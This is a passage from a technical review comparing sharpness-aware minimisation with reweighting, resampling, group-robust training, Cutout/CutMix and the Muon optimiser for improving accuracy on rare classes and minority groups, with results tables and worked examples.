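Li, Xu and colleagues ran all these methods on the same networks, once with the ordinary loss and once with logit adjustment, which corrects each class's output during training according to its frequency. The table gives accuracy on rare classes in per cent:

| Dataset and loss | SGD | SAM | ImbSAM | CC-SAM | Focal-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ordinary | 54.0 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
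| CIFAR-100-LT, ordinary | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, adjusted | 70.1 | 78.2 | 80.1 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, adjusted | 28.6 | 32.2 | 31.0 | 32.3 | 32.5 |
| ImageNet-LT, adjusted | 31.8 | 33.1 | 32.6 | not tested | 34.4 |

With the ordinary loss, the corrections clearly beat plain SAM on CIFAR-10-LT, but on CIFAR-100-LT they only brought rare-class accuracy back to about the level of SGD. With logit adjustment, plain SAM did nearly as well as its corrected versions. Logit adjustment alone raised rare-class accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 9.0% to 28.6%, far more than any version of SAM did.

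Extra computation accounts for some of the remaining difference. When Li, Xu and colleagues trained plain SAM for 50% more passes to match Focal-SAM's computation, its rare-class accuracy on ImageNet-LT rose to 34.8%, slightly above Focal-SAM's 34.4%. Focal-SAM was still slightly more accurate across all classes, at 54.3% against 53.8%.

Zhou, Qu and colleagues report larger gains for ImbSAM. With the ordinary loss, it raised rare-class accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 10.3% to 21.6%, while plain SAM reached 10.2%. Accuracy on common classes was slightly lower with ImbSAM (68.5%) than with SGD (69.3%). On CIFAR-100-LT, ImbSAM reached 19.4% on rare classes, six points above SGD. Li, Xu and colleagues found a lead of only 0.6 points. Zhou and Qu's team had more accurate networks even with SGD, so differences in the training set-up probably affect how much ImbSAM helps.

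The same team also tested anomaly detection, where the anomalies form a single rare class. They trained two detectors on features from a frozen network and averaged the area under the ROC curve over five image datasets. Plain SAM slightly lowered the average for both detectors, from 90.6 to 90.4 and from 91.6 to 91.0 out of 100. ImbSAM raised it to 91.8 and 92.2. The second detector already resampled the anomalies. When fewer than 10% of the anomalies were available for training, ImbSAM made this detector slightly worse at finding them.

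Lyu and colleagues' method, SSE-SAM, starts with a version of SAM with a larger radius for rare classes and switches to ImbSAM after 70% of training. On CIFAR-10-LT with the ordinary loss, it reached 72.8% accuracy on rare classes, compared with 65.8% for ImbSAM and 60.4% for SAM. Its rare-class accuracy overtook ImbSAM's only after the switch. As with the late switches to SAM on ImageNet, early noise blocking alone can't explain this gain.

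### Flatness when class proportions change

A balanced test set has different class proportions from the training set, so these experiments also test whether flatness predicts accuracy under such a shift. The flatness of the average loss predicted it poorly. In Rangwani and colleagues' CIFAR-10-LT networks, the largest eigenvalue of the average loss was almost the same with SGD (13.4) and SAM (12.6), but balanced accuracy was 75.8% with SGD and 80.9% with SAM. The largest eigenvalue for a single class predicted accuracy no better. It was about 23 for both the class with 5,000 images and the class with 83, although SGD's accuracy on them differed by more than 40 points. The smallest eigenvalue did differ between the two classes.

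Zhou, Li and colleagues compared networks trained with different methods for unbalanced data by adding random noise to the classifier's weights and measuring how much the loss rose. For small amounts of noise, networks trained with MiSLAS were about as flat as those from ordinary training or flatter, while those trained with LDAM-DRW and GCL were sharper. The paper's balanced accuracies for CIFAR-10-LT are 70.7% for ordinary training, 77.0% for LDAM-DRW, 82.1% for MiSLAS and 82.7% for GCL, so the sharpest networks were not the least accurate. The methods use different losses, which makes their sharpness hard to compare exactly.

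The same paper reports that adding existing flattening techniques to methods for unbalanced data helped little and often reduced accuracy. The techniques included weight averaging, gradient penalties and perturbing the model, but not SAM itself.

SAM still helped when the style of the images changed. Li, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text, on ImageNet-LT. SAM raised rare-class accuracy from 51.0% to 54.3% on ordinary photographs and from 21.4% to 26.1% on sketches of the same classes. They didn't vary the proportions of groups within a class, so this result doesn't show how SAM would affect accuracy on waterbirds on land.

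### Labelled minority groups

Worst-group accuracy is the relevant measure for minority groups. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that the Waterbirds training set is 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. Blond men make up 1% of the CelebA training set.

Springer and colleagues trained networks with both SGD and SAM on these two datasets, but their test error weights each group's error by its share of the training set. A 20-point change in accuracy on waterbirds on land, in either direction, would change this weighted error by only about 0.2 points. The test error therefore doesn't show whether SAM helps or hurts the worst group. SAM's lower probing errors don't show this either, because a probe replaces the network's own output layer.

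Results on rare classes are a poor substitute for results on minority groups. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds are the less common class, so a correction based on class counts would give them more weight in the uphill move. But waterbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by about 22 to 1, so most of the extra weight would go to images whose background supports the correct label. To apply ImbSAM or Focal-SAM to the minority group itself, a developer would need the group label of every training image.

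The choice of radius, τ, could also determine the outcome. Springer and colleagues tried four learning rates with τ values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07, as well as zero, which is SGD. These are far below the values that helped most on rare classes, which were 0.5 to 0.8 in Rangwani and colleagues' experiments and about 0.3 in the Focal-SAM experiments. Springer and colleagues also tested 16 settings for SAM and four for SGD, so taking the best result for each would slightly favour SAM even if the two methods were equally good.

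If a developer chooses τ by average accuracy, a group that makes up 1% of the data will hardly affect the choice. Choosing it by worst-group accuracy requires group labels in the validation set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) therefore lists whether each method it compares uses group labels in training, in validation or in both. Accuracy measured on a small group is also noisy. With 100 validation images of waterbirds on land, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about five points, so the best of 16 settings might have come out ahead by chance. A reliable comparison would need separate test images and several runs of each method.

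SAM may have less to improve in a pretrained network, which already has many useful features. Springer and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) measures worst-group accuracy on six datasets, also using pretrained networks, for both text and images. In the CLIP experiments of Li, Xu and colleagues, SAM raised rare-class accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 66.1% to 70.8% when they updated all of the image weights, but only from 79.2% to 79.4% when they updated a small set of parameters.

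### SAM with and without reweighting

The three teams that tested plain SAM both with and without a correction for class frequency all found that it helped rare classes more with one. The table shows how many percentage points rare-class accuracy changed when SAM replaced SGD, at an imbalance ratio of 100. The corrected loss is deferred reweighting for Rangwani and colleagues and logit adjustment for the other two:

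| Team | Dataset | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangwani and colleagues | CIFAR-10-LT | −0.6 | +11.7 |
| Lyu and colleagues | CIFAR-10-LT | +5.6 | +7.9 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10-LT | +2.7 | +8.1 |
| Rangwani and colleagues | CIFAR-100-LT | −0.2 | +6.0 |
| Lyu and colleagues | CIFAR-100-LT | +1.3 | +5.0 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-100-LT | −2.0 | +3.6 |

Without any correction for class imbalance, SAM improved accuracy on the rare classes in two of the three CIFAR-10-LT experiments, where those classes have between 50 and about 140 images each. In the third, SGD's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, which could have hidden a moderate gain. On CIFAR-100-LT, where rare classes have between 5 and 19 images, SAM alone made no consistent difference. On ImageNet-LT, Lyu and colleagues found that SAM alone gave a gain of 2.7 points, but Zhou,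 Qu and colleagues found no gain.

SAM doesn't always help rare classes, even when it is combined with a correction for them. When Zhou, Qu and colleagues added SAM to weight balancing, which helps rare classes by penalising large weights, accuracy on common classes rose from 68.5% to 76.1%, but accuracy on rare ones fell from 35.9% to 25.3%. Other teams combined SAM with vector scaling, a loss that rescales and shifts each class's outputs. On CIFAR-100-LT, Li, Xu and colleagues found that adding SAM lowered rare-class accuracy by 1.8 points, while the other two teams in the table each found a gain of about five points.

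SAM may need a correction partly because a network trained on unbalanced classes tends to predict the common labels. Even if SAM improves the features of a rare class, the output layer may still assign its images to a common class. White tigers don't face this bias within their class, because yellow tigers have the same label. SAM alone might therefore help white tigers more than it helps a rare class with the same number of images.

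## Comparison with resampling, reweighting and other optimisers

A developer can help a network recognise white tigers without changing the optimiser. In the patch model, SGD fails on them because few images contain their signal and every image contains noise that the network can memorise. A remedy can raise the minority fraction, strengthen the signal, limit noise memorisation, or change how much each example counts in the loss. SAM mainly limits noise memorisation, but also changes the relative influence of different examples. Some alternatives act on the cause more directly, and most require less computation than SAM.

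### Copying the slow examples

Nguyen and colleagues designed a resampling method, USEFUL, to give ordinary training the more even feature learning that they had found in SAM. It raises the minority fraction in four steps:

1. Train the network briefly, for about 8 of the planned 200 passes on CIFAR-10 or 20 on CIFAR-100.
2. Split the images of each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs.
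3. Add one copy of every image in the cluster with the higher average loss.
4. Restart from the original starting weights and train on the enlarged dataset.

The clusters separate because images with a fast feature soon produce similar outputs. On CIFAR-10, the slow cluster held about 30% of the images, often ones in which the object was small or partly out of the frame. If those are exactly the images without the fast feature, copying each one once lowers the share of images with that feature from 70% to 54%, and the slow feature grows 1.3 times as fast relative to the fast one as before. SAM's first step had a similar effect in the earlier example with two features.

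White tigers would benefit less. If a class of 500 photographs has 20 white tigers, all in a slow cluster of 150, adding one copy of that cluster raises their share only from 4% to 6.2%.

The table shows test error on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.1 points. TrivialAugment is a method that randomly alters the training images:

| Training method | Original data | With USEFUL |
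|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.07% | 4.79% |
| SAM | 4.23% | 4.04% |
| SAM with TrivialAugment | 4.06% | 3.49% |

USEFUL improved SGD's results by a third as much as switching to SAM did. It also improved SAM's results, by about two thirds as much as it improved SGD's, so SAM probably leaves part of the bias towards fast features in place. The extra training steps don't explain the gains, because copying random images helped considerably less.

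On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had ten times as many images as its smallest, USEFUL lowered the error from 10.01% to 9.53% with SGD and from 8.85% to 8.22% with SAM. On Waterbirds, SAM improved performance on a balanced test set by 6.21%, and USEFUL with SGD by 5.8%. Performance on a balanced test set is more relevant to minority groups than an average dominated by the common ones, but it isn't worst-group accuracy.

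The larger datasets make training 1.3 to 1.6 times as expensive as plain SGD, plus the short first run, whereas SAM doubles the cost.

### Copying hard problems for language models

The extra time and memory SAM needs are a bigger obstacle for language models. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training with a version of SAM adapted to these models took over six times as long as with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and used about twice the memory, so they tried copying examples instead.

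They first prove, for a simplified attention model, that SAM learns features at more even speeds early in training than gradient descent does. The difference can be small. For example, one feature might be eight times as strong as another, with weights that start at 0.1 and have to reach 0.5 for the strong feature and 1 for the weak one. If τ is half the largest value the theorem allows, then by their equations the weak feature takes 72 times as long to learn as the strong one under gradient descent and 70 times as long under SAM. Both features also take over 40% longer to learn under SAM.

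To find hard examples, they trained a small model with 70 million parameters for a third of a pass through 262,000 mathematics problems. They recorded each problem's loss at five points, split the problems into two clusters by these losses, and copied the harder cluster, about 38% of the data. They then fine-tuned four larger models with AdamW. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

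| Model | Original data | Random copies | Hard copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2% | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3% | not tested | 20.5% |
| Phi2-2.7B | 56.5% | not tested | 58.0% |

The random copies are a good control because they add the same number of training steps but don't produce the gain. The size of the gain is less certain, since repeated runs of Phi2 with the small model's selection averaged 57.3%, which halves its improvement. The benchmarks also measure average accuracy, so they don't show whether the models got better at rare kinds of problem. Gangavarapu and colleagues couldn't finish their SAM run in six days, so they have no benchmark accuracy for SAM to compare with copying.

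### Why a larger weight can stop mattering

Giving an example k times the weight in the loss has almost the same effect as adding k − 1 copies. Early in training, it multiplies the example's influence by k. Later, the example's pull falls roughly as exp(−m), where m is its margin, so a heavily weighted example soon has little pull left. After training for time t, its margin is about

m ≈ log t + log k + constant

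A weight of 24 therefore adds only 3.2 to the margin, while log t keeps growing.

In the earlier worked example, 96 images have the common signal and four have the rare one. A weight of 24 on the rare images gives both kinds the same total weight. The same scaling argument gives these errors on new images:

| Stage of training | Rare images | Common images |
|---|---|---|
| No extra weight | 46% | 1.5% |
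| Weight of 24, all margins still small | 33% | 33% |
| Weight of 24, common images fitted with 99.99% confidence | 45% | 1.7% |

The weight helps rare images early in training but also does a lot of harm, because the noise of four images then disturbs every prediction. Most of the effect has gone by the time the network has fitted all the training data. Adding 92 new rare images would bring both errors to about 6%, because the noise in different images partly cancels out, whereas copies repeat the same noise.

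In practice, the copies aren't quite identical, because training usually crops and flips each one at random. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues found that copying examples worked better than weighting them. When they doubled the loss of the slow cluster, SGD had an error of 5.33% on CIFAR-10, worse than with no weighting or copying. The random changes would also explain why copying helped more when they added TrivialAugment, which makes the copies differ more.

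*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) recounts a general result that explains the fading. Gradient descent on a linear classifier that can separate its training data converges to the direction with the widest margin, which depends on the examples but not on their weights. Convergence was extremely slow in the paper's experiments, so weights can still matter when a real training run stops.

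Early stopping and weight decay preserve the effect of reweighting by keeping margins small. SAM may do the same. In the experiments on rare classes, it left a higher training loss than SGD, and it helped more when combined with a correction for class frequency.

Weighting or copying images by loss also risks emphasising mislabelled ones, which have high losses too. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* instead gives more weight to training images whose features resemble those of a small validation set with group labels, in which rare groups count for more. USEFUL still helped when some labels were wrong and Nguyen and colleagues combined it with MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. With 10% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, SAM's error fell from 5.15% to 4.75%.

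### Methods that use group labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation is the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues used, and it works by changing the weight of each group. In the notation of *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), it solves

minimise over f the maximum over λ of Σ_g λ_g L_g(f)

where L_g is the loss on group g and the weights λ_g are at least zero and add up to one. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists its worst-group accuracy as 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, about 31 and 48 points above ordinary training in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. To avoid the fading problem, Sagawa and colleagues had to add strong weight decay or stop training early. On a census task in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine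 Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), the method raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 56%. But it needs a group label for every training and validation example, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. A developer would have to know about the white tigers and mark each one.

Last-layer retraining needs fewer labels. A developer trains the network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on held-out images. In the best-performing version, the held-out set has equal numbers from each group, so the minority fraction changes only for the last layer. Hill and colleagues' experiments suggest that the benefit comes from this group balance rather than from using images the network hadn't already fitted, which they had first suspected. Retraining gave no improvement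 over ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, but a large improvement when it was better balanced. The method can't supply a feature that the earlier layers never learned, but SAM could help those layers learn it. Springer and colleagues' balanced probes, which are essentially retrained last layers, had lower errors on networks trained with SAM.

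### Cutout and CutMix

Cutout blanks out a random part of each training image. CutMix replaces part of an image with a piece of another and mixes the two labels in proportion. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, analysed both in a patch model with many rare signals. Each example has one patch with a feature, one with strong noise and several with weaker noise. As in the earlier patch model with two signals, learning speed depends on a feature's frequency and on a noise vector's length. Oh and Yun assume this order, from fastest to slowest:

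common features, strong noise, rare features, weak noise, extremely rare features

Ordinary training learns the common features and then fits the remaining examples through their strong noise. Those examples then have almost no further effect on training, so the network doesn't learn their features even after a very long run. Oh and Yun prove that the network labels every training example correctly but does no better than guessing on new examples with rare or extremely rare features.

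Cutout sometimes removes the strong noise, leaving the weak noise and the feature. The network learns rare features faster than weak noise, but it still misses extremely rare ones because there are too many weak noise patches to remove at once. With CutMix, the network learns common, rare and extremely rare features. The loss on mixed images is lowest when every patch of an image contributes equally to the output, so the network can't rely on noise alone.

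If 80% of examples have common features, 15% rare ones and 5% extremely rare ones, the theorems imply a test accuracy of about 90% for ordinary training, 97.5% for Cutout and nearly 100% for CutMix. Oh and Yun simulated data with these proportions, and each method learned the kinds of feature the theorems predict, although the simulation's other settings didn't meet all of the theorems' conditions.

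These theorems about rare signals are stronger than any for SAM, because they cover signals with their own directions and how often those signals occur. But they require each feature to appear in well over √n of the n training examples, so four white tigers among 100 images would be too few. They also assume a network with only two filters and noise exactly orthogonal to the features. In a real photograph, Cutout can remove the white coat as easily as a distracting branch, and CutMix makes the network memorise noise along with the features.

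### Muon

SGD learns a strong or common feature quickly because that feature contributes a large part of the gradient. Muon, an optimiser that developers now use for large language models, removes most of this difference. It treats the gradient of each layer as a matrix and splits it into separate directions, each with its own size:

G = U S Vᵀ

The matrix S holds the sizes. Muon sets them all to one, so the update is

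W ← W − η U Vᵀ

In practice, it also averages gradients over recent steps and computes the split only approximately.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, analysed a simplified version of Muon in a linear model where every class has its own signal. Under gradient descent, the model initially learns a class with a twentieth as many examples as another a twentieth as fast. Under simplified Muon, it learns all classes at the same rate until each is fitted. Both methods end at the same solution, so the rare class benefits only if training stops early. The analysis uses the expected loss over all possible data, so there is no training noise to memorise.

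In the experiments, Muon's benefit was also largest early in training. In a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images in half of the classes and 250 in the others, Muon reached about 20% accuracy on the rare classes after one pass, while a normalised form of SGD was still below 10%. Muon kept a smaller lead later. In fine-tuning a pretrained network, however, Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, did best on the rare classes. Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on both CelebA and a language task. It was slightly worse than Adam on the language task and caught up with Adam on CelebA only with longer fine-tuning. Weighting the loss by class did more than Muon to balance learning across classes.

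Learning every direction at the same rate isn't always an advantage. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on images of handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position indicated the label, then tested them on digits without the pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel had been faint in training, because it learned the stronger digit shapes first, but worse when the pixel had been bright. In another task, a network trained with simplified Muon memorised each combination of inputs and outputs it had seen, while one trained with SGD found the rule they shared. The noise of a single photograph is also a weak direction, so Muon could memorise it faster as well as learning a white coat faster.

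Muon's behaviour also depends on batch size. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that noise from small batches restores the order in which strong features come first. In their model, a direction with gradient a and noise of standard deviation s has an expected step of

erf(a / (√2 s))

where erf is the error function. Without noise, directions with gradients of 1 and 0.1 get equal steps. With s = 1, the expected steps are 0.68 and 0.08, nearly as unequal as the gradients themselves. Vasudeva and colleagues used batches of 2,048 images on CIFAR-10, which may have favoured Muon. Their language model learned rare words faster with Muon even with batches of 32, however, so the advantage doesn't depend entirely on large batches.

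### Costs, labels and evidence

The table compares the methods and gives each one's compute as a multiple of ordinary SGD's. It lists only the labels that training needs in addition to the class labels.

| Method | What it changes | Compute | Extra labels | Evidence on rare data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Noise memorisation, pull of each example | 2 | None | Theorem for one signal; mixed results on rare classes |
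| USEFUL | Minority fraction, through copies | 1.3 to 1.6 | None | Small gains in average accuracy, also on unbalanced classes |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Weight of each group | About 1 | Group of every training image | Large gains in worst-group accuracy |
| Last-layer retraining | Minority fraction for the last layer | Just over 1 | Groups in a held-out set | Large gains if the network has learned the feature |
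| Cutout and CutMix | Noise memorisation | About 1 | None | Theorems and simulations with rare features |
| Muon | Relative speed of learning each direction | Just over 1 | None | Faster than SGD on rare classes; no consistent lead over Adam |

Methods that need no extra labels for training may still need them for tuning. For example, Vasudeva and colleagues chose each optimiser's settings on CelebA by worst-group accuracy on validation images. A developer who doesn't know about the white tigers can't do this and might choose settings that help yellow tigers instead.

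For that developer, the most obvious alternatives to SAM are Cutout and CutMix, which also limit noise memorisation without group labels and take half the compute. Oh and Yun compare them only with ordinary training, so it is unknown whether SAM would learn anything about a rare subclass that CutMix misses. A direct test would be to train the same network with SGD, SAM, CutMix, and SAM with CutMix on a class whose rare images have labels used only for testing.
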